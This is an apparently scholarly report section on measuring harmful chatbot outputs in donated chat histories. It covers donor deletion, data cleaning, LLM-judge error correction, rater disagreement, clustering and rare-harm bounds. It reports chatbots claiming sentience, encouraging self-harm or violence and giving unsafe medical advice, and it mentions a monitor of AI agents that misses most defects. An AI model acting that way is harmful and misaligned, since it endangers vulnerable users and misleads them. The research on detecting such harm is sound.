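The best evidence on selective deletion comes from social media. Wedel and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, asked members of a German online panel for their Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube data in 2024, and again about six months later. Donors received €5 for the first platform and €3 for each additional one. Before submitting, they could search their data and delete anything they didn't want to share.

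| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,318 | 1,159 |
| Donors | 297 (12.8%) | 162 (14.0%) |
| Donors who removed something | 40 (13.5%) | 17 (10.5%) |

The donation rate rose slightly, but 68% of the first-wave donors didn't donate again, either because they declined or had left the survey. Facebook changed the structure of its export during the second wave, which broke the researchers' script, and they lost an unknown number of donations as a result.

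Few donors removed anything, but those who did removed a lot. Among people who donated in only one wave and edited a list, such as their comments or searches, the average share deleted was 80% for Facebook, 68% to 93% for Instagram, 43% to 50% for TikTok and 15% to 26% for YouTube. These donors were also younger than the others, with an average age of 31 compared with 38.

Wedel and colleagues suggest that people may remove less data as they get used to donating, but they also consider whether distrustful donors drop out. Their results fit the second explanation better. Of the 40 people who removed data in the first wave, 37 never donated again, and the other three removed data in both waves. Repeating a study may therefore make the files look more complete because people who remove data stop donating.

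Donors mostly removed text they had written, the names of accounts they followed or that followed them, and records of logins and locations. None deleted TikTok watch histories, which consist of links and times that reveal little at a glance. A chatbot export is almost entirely readable text, much of it written by the donor, so donors may well remove more from it.

The study counted only what people removed inside the donation tool. Chatbot users can also delete conversations before they request the export, and those who have already heard about a study can do so because of it. OpenAI's export now includes a searchable viewer, which helps donors understand what they are sharing but also makes an embarrassing chat easier to find. Donors can then delete the chat from ChatGPT and request a new file, and the researchers would have no sign that anything was missing.

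Suppose users delete a share *a* of harmful conversations and a share *b* of the others. The donation-ratio formula, with *r* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), then gives the rate of harm in the remaining conversations. If 1% of conversations are harmful and users delete 30% of those but 2% of the others, the observed rate is about 0.72%. The bias should be smaller for harms that users don't recognise. Someone who believes a wrong dosage has no reason to delete the conversation, unless the illness is embarrassing.

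### What researchers remove

Researchers clean donated conversations to protect the people in them. In the health study, a script in the donor's browser removed names and contact details before the upload, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella explain. Zaman and Hoque describe software that put generic placeholders where people and places had been. But details that identify someone can also be what makes an answer dangerous. In each of these invented cases, the chatbot answered "yes, that's fine":

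| What the cleaning removes | What the user asked | What the judge can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Whether she can take St John's wort with the contraceptive pill | That she meant this herb, which can make the pill less effective, because the software took "St John" for a person |
| Ages | Whether his eight-month-old can eat honey | That the child is under one and could get botulism |
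| Places | Whether he can wait a week with a fever after a trip to Ghana | That he may have malaria |
| Long messages | Whether she can take ibuprofen, after pasting in a long hospital letter | That the letter mentions kidney failure, which makes ibuprofen risky |

Cleaning can also make a safe answer look dangerous. If the software deletes the sentence in which a user says she is an anaesthetist, an ordinary reply about sedative doses may look reckless.

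A dataset cleaned for one purpose may be useless for another. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million user messages in the four-country donations. To test whether a language model could guess who the users were without being told, they discarded ChatGPT's replies and removed every message in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. That was sensible for their question, but a harm study couldn't use the remaining data.

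Heavy cleaning can destroy the evidence of harm and still leave a privacy risk. After heavy cleaning, the model identified donors' country and gender fairly well, scoring 0.86 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A better approach is to replace details instead of deleting them. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from ten people's conversations with a companion app, replaces names with consistent substitutes but keeps what people said about their health. It argues in its ethics statement that a benchmark without this material "would measure a different task". In a harm study, "eight months" could become "under one year", and "Ghana" could become "a country with malaria". Researchers could also score the original text on a secure server and clean only the version they share. Either way, they should score a sample before and after cleaning to measure how much the cleaning changes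 the harm rate.

### The observer effect

People may behave differently when they know researchers are watching (the observer effect). Karnam and colleagues argue that donated exports avoid this problem, unlike WildChat, whose users knew they were being recorded.

The argument is right about conversations that took place before the donor heard of the study, since the study can't have changed what the donor asked or what the chatbot replied. But the study can still change which of those conversations reach the researchers. A WildChat user with an embarrassing question may never ask it, while a donor may have asked it, received a harmful answer and deleted both. That deletion is a serious loss for a study of harmful outputs, because the chatbot did give someone that answer.

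The argument is weaker for conversations after the invitation. A ChatGPT export can take up to seven days to arrive, so it is safest to exclude conversations after the date the donor first heard about the study. In a study with repeated donations, participants know after the first round that researchers may ask for their later chats. They might then switch to temporary chats for sensitive subjects, and the later exports would have much the same problem as WildChat.

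### Auditing the files

The most useful check takes little effort and comes before recruitment. A researcher opens a test account, deletes one chat, holds one temporary chat, edits a prompt, regenerates several answers, uploads a photo, has a voice conversation and saves a memory, recording each step in a diary. Comparing the export with the diary would settle many of the "not stated" entries in the table above. The researcher should repeat the test during the study, because companies change their formats without warning.

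The researchers can plot each donor's conversations per week and look for gaps. This can reveal that someone deleted a whole month, but not that they deleted a few chats. Karnam and colleagues' donors averaged about one conversation every day and a half, so one missing conversation would leave a gap of about three days. Gaps can also appear when nothing was deleted. For example, the students in Ammari and colleagues' study used ChatGPT less during the holidays.

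Other files in the export may reveal deletions that the dates don't. The ChatGPT exports that Karnam and colleagues collected contained separate lists of the answers users had rated and the conversations they had shared. If one of these lists refers to a conversation that isn't in the main file, the user may have deleted that conversation. An uploaded file that no conversation mentions is another clue, because deleting a chat doesn't delete files that the user saved separately. The test account can show whether these traces survive a deletion. A message whose parent is missing suggests that someone edited the file or that part of it was lost.

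The researchers should also count the conversations, messages and branches in the original file, after the donor's review and after cleaning. The software on the donor's device can make the first count without sending any text. If the original file held 400 conversations and 310 remain after cleaning, the researchers will at least know how many were lost and at which stage.

A count of the original file misses chats that users deleted before requesting it, so the questionnaire should ask about them. It could ask whether people ever delete chats, whether they deleted any after hearing about the study, roughly how many, and on what subjects. It should also ask whether they use temporary chats for health or personal problems. Some people will forget or deny doing these things, but the answers would give at least a rough idea of *a* and *b*. A second export from some donors a few months later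 would provide a firmer figure, because any conversation in the first file but not the second has since disappeared. However, those who agree to a second request may be the ones who delete least, as in Wedel and colleagues' study.

Measurement, extraction and consent error still apply, with changes. Researchers must extend consent error to include chats that users deleted before the study began. When a detail about the user is missing, they must also treat the score of every reply that depended on that detail as possibly wrong.

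## Judging which outputs are harmful

Once researchers have usable files, they must decide which replies in them are harmful. There are usually too many replies for people to read, so an LLM judge labels them. The judge can miss harmful replies and flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it does not flag.

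### From rubric to label

Judging starts with a rubric, which defines the harm and gives examples that count and examples that don't. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* began with 53 codes, which the researchers drafted after reading samples of the logs. Over three rounds, they labelled messages themselves, compared their labels with the judge's, and rewrote the definitions where the two differed. They ended up with 28 codes.

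The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then received each message along with the three before it, and scored how strongly the message matched a code on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 7 was enough for a match on most codes, but the researchers required a 9 for codes about self-harm and violence. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

Next, people should label a new sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to be new because a judge usually does better on the messages that researchers used to refine its instructions. It also has to include messages the judge did not flag, because reading only the flagged ones shows how many are false alarms but not what the judge missed.

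### Correcting the rate

The judge's flags consist of the harmful replies it caught and the harmless ones it flagged by mistake. If *p* is the true rate, the observed rate is therefore

observed = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

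In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, 21.5% of the health conversations in India were high-risk. They did not measure the judge's sensitivity or specificity, but suppose its sensitivity was 0.80:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 26.9% |
| 0.95 | 22.0% |
| 0.90 | 16.4% |

At a specificity of 0.95, the misses and false alarms would almost cancel out, but at 0.90, nearly two fifths of the flags would be false alarms.

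Even a good judge could have a specificity of 0.90 in this study, because false alarms on individual replies accumulate under the lowest-score rule. A judge that correctly passes 99% of harmless replies would correctly pass only about 90% of harmless conversations with ten replies, if its mistakes are independent. Researchers therefore have to measure the judge's error rates for the same unit, reply or conversation, as the rate they want to correct.

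The correction also magnifies any mistake in its inputs, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This number, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) describes a judge whose J on biology questions was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. On those questions, a correction that assumed equal error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.

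A judge's accuracy could also differ between the groups researchers compare, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, or Nigeria and Brazil. The judge may be worse at reading Portuguese than English, or may overlook mistakes that a newer model words more smoothly. Each group therefore needs its own human labels.

### When the harm is rare

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 0.5% of replies. The correction then gives

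(0.005 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = −0.6%

A judge with a specificity of 99% would flag about 1% of replies even if none of them were harmful. If it flags only 0.5% of a large dataset, correcting for false positives gives a negative rate of harmful replies, which is impossible. The judge's specificity on that dataset must be at least about 99.5%, so the estimate of 99% was too low.

A judge's specificity is easy to misestimate. In a sample of 200 harmless replies, a judge with a specificity of 99% would produce two false alarms on average, and one with 99.7% would produce 0.6, a difference too small to detect reliably. To show with 95% confidence that the specificity exceeds 99.5%, researchers would need about 600 harmless replies without a single false alarm.

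Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero, since a rate can't be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a language model to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, does this whenever the model flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs of comments. In a study of harm, however, readers could mistake the zero for evidence that the chatbot is safe.

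The correction is also useless if the judge flags nothing. This happened in part of *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that monitors AI agents handling transactions and recognises only about a fifth of the known types of defect. When a judge does flag cases, the corrected estimate can also be very imprecise. In the paper's illustration, a judge with a sensitivity of around 0.2 flags one case in ten, and the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

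### Combining human labels with the judge's scores

Prediction-powered inference is a more robust method, because it doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample, and the researchers calculate how far the judge's rate in that sample was from the human one. They then subtract the difference from the judge's rate in the rest of the data:

estimate = judge's rate in the rest − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

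Suppose an LLM judge flags 21.5% of 15,055 conversations. In a separate random sample of 500, it flags 110 (22%), while people find 90 harmful (18%). The judge's rate in the sample is 4 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 21.5% − 4%, or 17.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is. In large samples, it is also more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

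The judge may still improve precision less than researchers hope. If 35 of its 110 flags were false alarms and it missed 15 harmful conversations, the standard error would be 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the 500 human labels alone. Adding about 210 human labels would improve precision by the same amount. PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, adjusts the weight given to the judge's scores so that a poor judge adds little noise.

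For a rare harm, a random sample of 500 might contain no harmful replies at all. It is then better to sample the flagged and the passed replies separately. For example, suppose the judge flags 500 of 100,000 replies:

| | Replies | People read | Harmful among these | Estimated total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 60 | 150 |
| Passed | 99,500 | 1,000 | 1 | about 100 |

The estimated rate is 250 in 100,000, or 0.25%, and this method can never give a negative rate. But two fifths of the estimate comes from the single harmful reply that people found among the 1,000. The judge could plausibly have missed anywhere from 3 to 550 harmful replies, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.15% to 0.7%. Even if people had found none, the judge could have missed about 300.

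The judge's scores can help narrow this range. Misses are probably most common just below the cutoff, so people should read more of the replies there and fewer of those that scored 0. The researchers then weight each reply to account for how likely they were to select it.

### How the delusion study checked its judge

Moore and colleagues used nearly this design. For each of their 28 codes, they took ten messages that the judge had flagged and ten chosen at random, 560 in total. Three researchers labelled each message without seeing the judge's label, which matched the majority label for 77.9% of messages.

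Some of this agreement is due to chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge's kappa was 0.566, and a similar measure of agreement among the researchers themselves was 0.613. These figures can't be used to correct a rate, however, because half of the sample came from messages the judge had flagged. That makes misses look rarer than they are:

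| | Whole sample | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 560 | 280 |
| Sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Specificity | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.45 |

In the random half, the judge flagged 49 messages (17.5%), while the human majority found a match in only 25 (8.9%). The judge's rates were about twice the human ones on average, but the gap varied greatly between codes. The finding that the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages looks sound, because people upheld 13 of the 14 flags they checked for that code. They upheld only 4 of the 13 they checked for attributing grand significance to the user, so the reported rate of 37.5% of messages is probably much too high, although with so few messages checked, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 9% to 61%.

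Two researchers read every user message that the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). Reading every flagged message is the best protection against false alarms when a harm is rare, but it doesn't find messages the judge missed. Users wrote about half of the 391,562 messages. If just 1 in 2,000 of the unflagged user messages expressed suicidal thoughts, the judge would have missed about 100, more than the 69 the researchers confirmed.

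Moore and colleagues report reviewing the 214 flagged user messages but not the chatbot's flagged replies, which matter more for measuring harmful outputs. In their sample, people upheld only 3 of 10 flags for encouraging self-harm and 3 of 10 for encouraging violence. The finding that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 9.9% of cases where a user had expressed suicidal thoughts is therefore uncertain. Flags are probably more accurate directly after a suicidal message than elsewhere, but nobody has checked. The judge flagged 285 replies for these two codes, so reading them all would have taken only slightly longer than reading the user messages.

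The researchers recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read. That seems right.

### How the health study checked its judge

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella took 100 health conversations from each country, and one of them read the 128 that the judge had rated high-risk. This author found a concrete fault in every one, such as doses of a prescription drug without any safeguards. This is only weak evidence that false alarms are very rare. The author knew that the judge had flagged these conversations and was sorting them by what was wrong with them, which makes it easy to find a fault. The team had used a better method to check the model that sorted conversations by topic. An author labelled 100 messages without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with the model on 82%.

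They argue that any harmful replies the judge missed would only make their estimates conservative. This is true only if false alarms are as rare as the reading suggests. In the Indian example above, the corrected rate is higher than the published one at a specificity of 0.95 and lower at 0.90.

The 400 sampled conversations also included 272 that the judge had passed, but the paper reports no assessment of these. If a doctor had read all 400 in random order without seeing the scores, the study could have estimated how often the judge flagged harmless conversations and how often it passed harmful ones.

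The samples have another peculiarity. They contain far more high-risk conversations than the full data would lead us to expect (the sample figures follow from percentages in the paper):

| High-risk share | All health conversations | Sample that the author read | Conversations with a user profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 31% | 29.3% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 27% | 26.1% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 36% | 38.3% |
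| Pakistan | 26.3% | 34% | 36.5% |

Simple random samples of all health conversations would have contained about 91 high-risk ones, and chance is unlikely to account for the difference between 91 and 128. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella don't explain the difference. They may have drawn the samples from the 5,657 conversations for which they had a profile of the user's health, since such samples would contain about 130 high-risk conversations.

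If so, the check covers only users who had already revealed something about their health. Harm seems to be more common in this group, and if the judge's error rates are fixed, a smaller share of its flags will be false alarms where harm is more common. Its flags may therefore be less reliable in the other 9,898 conversations.

### AI-Wrapped and its compulsory red flags

In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) offered people an entertaining report on their year with ChatGPT or Claude in return for their chat history. They advertised on social media, and 82 adults in the United States took part between December 2025 and February 2026. Together, the participants had 48,495 conversations in 2025. *AI-Wrapped* found that 73.2% of the participants showed "Over-reliance on AI for Emotional and Professional Life Management".

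The software kept only users' messages. It removed code, cut messages off after 400 characters and discarded those with fewer than 10. A version of GPT-5 then wrote a profile of each person. It was instructed to use a witty and slightly ruthless tone, like a comedian with a therapy licence, and to list three "red flags" and three "green flags". Other software grouped the 246 red flags by theme, and GPT-4o named the groups. A participant counted as over-reliant if at least one of their three red flags was in the over-reliance group.

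Every participant received red flags, however sensibly they used AI. Of the 237 red flags that fitted a theme, 77 (32.5%) were about over-reliance. If the software had given each person three flags at random, each with a 32.5% chance of being about over-reliance, 69% of participants (1 − 0.675³) would have received at least one over-reliance flag. The reported 73.2% is barely higher. With five flags per person, the same calculation gives 86%.

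About a third of the red flags concerned over-reliance, but the instructions may have influenced that too. They described green flags as healthy use and "not just using AI as a crutch", which suggests over-reliance as the obvious red flag. The theme is also very broad, covering both work and emotions. A much more specific concern within it is the use of AI as a substitute for emotional support or therapy, which the researchers found among 20.7% of participants.

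Survey researchers would call this a leading question, like asking people to name their three worst drinking habits and then counting everyone who answers as having a drinking problem. More participants would not have reduced the error, because it comes from the instrument.

Participants described their reports as "accurate", but people often say this about vague descriptions of their personality. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the format may encourage stylised interpretations and list better validation as future work. The software didn't analyse the chatbot's replies, so the study also can't be used to estimate harmful outputs. A better instrument would have a separate question for each risk, allow the answer "none", and require a quotation as evidence.

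### How much the choice of judge matters

Researchers usually choose one judge and one set of instructions, and another choice might have given a different rate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts total survey error to this problem under the name "total evaluation error". In one test, four language models answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges then rated 141 of the answers as safe or unsafe, following several differently worded versions of the same instructions. The variance of the average rating came mainly from the judges:

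| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Answers differ within a category of hazard | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions in itself | under 0.5% |

About 94% of ratings were "safe", and raters disagreed mostly about the remaining borderline cases, which are mostly what a study of harm is about.

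Labelling more conversations doesn't reduce this error if the same judge labels them all. In Messing's projections, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every rating eight times cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a single judge. Having a second judge from another company label even a small part of their data would show how much their rates depend on the choice of judge.

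Researchers still need to choose the rubric carefully even though wording accounted for a tiny share, because Messing compared only wordings that kept the same rubric. In the health study, adding the user's history changed many verdicts. The method also measures agreement among judges rather than their accuracy. If all three miss a dangerous drug interaction, they will all label the reply safe, and only a comparison with human labels can reveal the mistake.

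### Role-play and fiction

Some false alarms occur because the judge takes fiction or metaphor literally. A user may quote song lyrics about suicide or ask for help with a murder scene. The delusion study's rubric therefore excludes fiction, games and role-play from its violence codes, and expressions such as "I died laughing" from its self-harm codes. Even after many revisions, the judge flagged a message about a mystical resurrection as encouraging self-harm, and one about blowing up "fake worlds" as encouraging violence. In each case, one of the three human raters did the same. The judge also received only three earlier messages, so it could easily miss a role-play that had begun fifty messages earlier.

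Nguyen and colleagues discarded transcripts that were entirely role-play, because what someone writes in character may not reflect their real state of mind. That is sensible in a study of how users rely on a chatbot, but less so in a study of harmful outputs. If a user asks the chatbot to play a chemist and the character correctly explains how to make a poison, the user could follow those instructions in real life.

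A declaration of love from a chatbot's character does harm mainly if the user takes it seriously, and whether they do can change over time. One participant in the delusion study began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. A rule that excluded all fiction would have removed the conversations in which that belief began. It is safer to label role-play separately and report the rate of harmful outputs with and without it.

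### When people disagree

So far, the human majority has served as the truth, but people often disagree about what counts. In the random half of the delusion study's sample, the rate depends heavily on how many of the three raters had to see a match:

| Raters who saw a match | Messages out of 280 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 13 | 4.6% |
| At least two | 25 | 8.9% |
| At least one | 47 | 16.8% |

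The judge flagged 49 messages, close to the number in the last row, although they may not be the same messages. Some of its apparent false alarms may therefore reflect a lower threshold for harm rather than a misreading.

Agreement also varied greatly between codes. The raters' kappa was 0.93 on whether the chatbot had discouraged self-harm, but only 0.17, little better than chance, on whether it had attributed grand significance to the user. No statistical correction can give a reliable rate for the second code, because the correction needs reliable human labels. The researchers would have to define that code more precisely first.

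A majority of raters can also be wrong. In one message, the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground. Two of the three raters decided that it was not misrepresenting its abilities, but Moore and colleagues later concluded that it probably was.

For medical advice, the raters should be doctors or nurses, but they may disagree too, for example about whether the chatbot should have told someone to go to hospital. The researchers can then average the votes, so a reply that two of three doctors consider dangerous counts as two thirds of a harmful reply. In the table above, this would give a rate of 10.1%. Prediction-powered inference works with such fractions as well as with yes-or-no labels.

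Processing error, called algorithmic error in the scheme for donated exports, **carries over with changes**. Survey researchers measure and correct for how often human coders put answers in the wrong category, and the same methods work for an LLM judge. But one judge often labels the whole dataset, so its mistakes don't average out as they might across a team of coders. For some harms, researchers must also decide what the correct label is before they can count mistakes.

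## Calculating the rate and its uncertainty

After people and software have labelled the conversations, the rate is the number of harmful conversations divided by the total. Estimating its uncertainty is harder. In the four-country study, 22% of the 15,555 health conversations were high-risk, and the textbook formula gives a margin of error of ±0.65 percentage points. But that formula assumes each conversation was drawn independently, and these came from only 754 people.

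### Many conversations from few people

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people on one street. Neighbours resemble each other, so the tenth interview there adds less information than the first. The design effect measures the loss. It is the variance of the estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. If every user contributes *m* conversations, it is

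design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the within-user correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users. At ρ = 0, one user's conversations are no more alike than conversations from different users, and at ρ = 1 they are all the same (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*). The effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by the design effect.

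The health study has 20.6 conversations per user on average, but the median is 5, so a few people must have supplied a large part of the data. Rutterford and colleagues warn that using the average size in the formula then understates the problem. A better version, which *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* credits to Eldridge and colleagues, also uses the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean:

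design effect = 1 + ((1 + CV²) × mean size − 1)ρ

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella don't report the CV, but 2 is plausible when the mean is four times the median.

| ρ | Effective conversations, equal sizes | Margin | Effective conversations, CV of 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,555 | ±0.7 points | 15,555 | ±0.7 points |
| 0.05 | 7,850 | ±0.9 points | 2,550 | ±1.6 points |
| 0.2 | 3,160 | ±1.4 points | 730 | ±3.0 points |

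Both values of ρ are realistic. At 0.05, users' high-risk rates would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points around the 22% average, and at 0.2, about 19 points. Users could differ this much because questions about symptoms and existing conditions were several times as likely to be high-risk as general health questions, and some people mostly ask about symptoms. The study's labels are public, so anyone can calculate ρ if the files link conversations to users.

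Clustering matters even more when researchers compare groups. The high-risk share was highest in Pakistan and lowest in Nigeria, a difference of 5.7 points. If the conversations were independent, the margin of error would be ±2.6 points. With a ρ of 0.1 and a CV of 2, it would be ±7.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella ran their significance tests on conversations, but because of the clustering they treat the p-values only as "indicative" and put more weight on the size of the differences.

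### Resampling users

In practice, researchers don't need to know ρ or the CV. They can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data again and again. The important point is to draw users:

1. Draw 754 users from the 754 in the data, with replacement. Some will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Keep all the conversations of each user drawn, and calculate the rate.
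3. Repeat this 2,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

Any weighting or correction for the judge's mistakes belongs inside step 2, so that its uncertainty enters the interval too.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calls this the cluster bootstrap and compares it with a hierarchical version, which also redraws the conversations within each user. Anglin's simulations concern the accuracy of software that labels texts, but the data have the same structure, with texts grouped by person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time with the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% with the hierarchical one. With about three texts per person, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary, but intervals from an ordinary bootstrap, which draws single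 texts, still contained the true value only about 92% of the time. These three coverage rates include a small correction for small samples.

The choice between the two versions probably matters little with 754 users, but it would matter with the 19 logs in the delusion study, where the cluster bootstrap would probably give intervals that are too narrow. Researchers who test models on benchmarks have a similar problem when several questions are about the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for the dependence between those questions with a formula instead of resampling.

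### The average conversation and the average user

Heavy users also affect what the rate means. Take five invented users:

| User | Health conversations | High-risk | User's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| E | 80 | 40 | 50% |

Of the 100 conversations, 43 were high-risk, so the rate per conversation is 43%. The average of the five users' own rates is 27%. The first rate is the one to use for estimating how much of the chatbot's health advice is unsafe, and the second for estimating what share of a typical user's health conversations are unsafe. The rate per conversation can also be the lower of the two. If only 4 of user E's conversations had been high-risk, it would be 7% and the average rate per user would be 18%.

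*Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the same choice in medical trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. In its example, the treatment effect is 5 in three small clusters and 1 in three large ones. The average effect is 1.4 if every participant counts equally and 3 if every cluster does. The two averages can differ whenever the effect varies with cluster size, which statisticians call informative cluster size.

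Kahan and colleagues also warn that some standard ways of handling clustering weight neither conversations nor users equally. A mixed-effects model, a common type of regression for grouped data, gives large clusters more weight than small ones, but less than in proportion to their size. For the five users above, with a ρ of 0.05, it would give a rate of about 33%. A researcher who chose this model only to get a correct margin of error would unknowingly change which rate they were estimating. Kahan and colleagues recommend deciding first whether conversations or users should count equally, then using a method that keeps those weights and adjusts only the standard error.

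The rate per conversation can depend on one person. Without user E, it would fall from 43% to 15%. The average per user is noisy because someone with a single conversation has a rate of either 0% or 100%. It also leaves out everyone with no health conversations, who made up 498 of the 1,252 donors in the health study. Researchers can easily report both averages, and a large difference between them shows that heavy and light users have different experiences.

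### Harms too rare to appear

The bootstrap fails when a sample contains no harmful outputs, because every resample also has a rate of zero and the interval has no width. The correct upper limit is the highest rate at which a harm could plausibly be absent from the sample. If a share *p* of users is affected, the chance that *n* randomly chosen users include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If none of 1,252 users had received a particular harmful output, the true share could still be as high as 3/1,252, or 0.24%.

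Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned to enroll 1,250 patients and calculated that finding no cases of liver damage would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says readers should ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. If the LLM judge catches only 80% of affected users, the limit for the chatbot rises from 0.24% to 0.30%. If affected users are also half as likely as other users to donate, it rises to 0.6%.

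Applying the rule to the 202,590 conversations instead of the users would give a limit of 0.0015%, which could be far too low because harms such as delusions are likely to be concentrated in a small share of users. Suppose that 0.2% of users receive the harmful output in a tenth of their conversations, and that everyone uses the chatbot equally often. The rate per conversation is then 0.02%, more than 13 times that limit, but a sample of 1,252 users still has an 8% chance of including nobody affected.

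How much a sample with no affected users should change anyone's mind also depends on the rates being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing how likely the result would be under two possible rates. Finding no affected users among 1,252 is 2.6 times as likely if the true share is 0.075% as if it is 0.15%, which is useful evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.06 times as likely at 0.005% as at 0.01%, so it barely helps distinguish between those two rates.

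Estimating a rare harm takes far more data than ruling out a common one. To estimate a share of 0.15% to within a quarter of its value (±0.0375 points) with 95% confidence, researchers need

*n* = 1.96² × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.000375² ≈ 41,000 users

and that is with random sampling and no refusals. Such a sample would contain about 61 affected users. The number of cases is what counts, so a harm one tenth as common would need ten times as many users. If only 27% of the people invited donated, as in Sehgal and colleagues' study on Prolific, the researchers would have to invite about 150,000 people. At the $5 per donor that Karnam and colleagues paid, the 41,000 exports would cost about $205,000.

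### Looking where harm is likely

Researchers can reduce these numbers by sampling more heavily where they expect harm, then giving each of those cases less weight. The image-sharing platform Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Software gives each item a risk score, and items with more views and higher scores are more likely to enter the sample. An LLM then labels the sampled items. The final estimate divides each item's weight by its chance of selection, so even poor risk scores don't bias the result. Across three policy areas, the method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

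The price is a loss of precision from unequal weights. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size for weights *w*:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, 0.5% of items broke the rules. Sampling items in proportion to their risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Using the square of the score narrowed it by roughly another 15% but reduced the effective sample size to 8% of the nominal size. Using the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

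A donation study could use the same idea in recruitment. Suppose 10% of users say in a screening survey that they use ChatGPT for emotional support. The researchers recruit 500 of them and 500 others, and give the two groups weights of 0.2 and 1.8. For a question unrelated to emotional support, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 610, which is 39% smaller than the actual sample. But if a harm affects 2% of the first group and 0.05% of the second, the estimate is as precise as one from a random sample of about 2,030 users. The risk is an unexpected case in the second group, where a single affected user would add 0.18 percentage points to the estimate, compared with 0.02 in the first group.

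Researchers who collect donations know only whom they invited and have to estimate the chance that a person accepts, whereas Pinterest has the exact chance of selection for each item.

### Weighting to known totals

Researchers can correct for unequal donation by weighting the donors to match known population totals. They can weight by sex alone, as in the earlier Indian example, or by every combination of age, sex, country and intensity of use. Using every combination soon makes the groups tiny. Four countries, three age groups, two sexes and three levels of use make 72 groups, or about ten people each in the health study. In Pakistan, only 21 of the study's users with health conversations were 36 or older. Raking, a common alternative, adjusts the weights to match the totals for age, then sex, then country, then use, and repeats the cycle until the weights match all four sets of totals.

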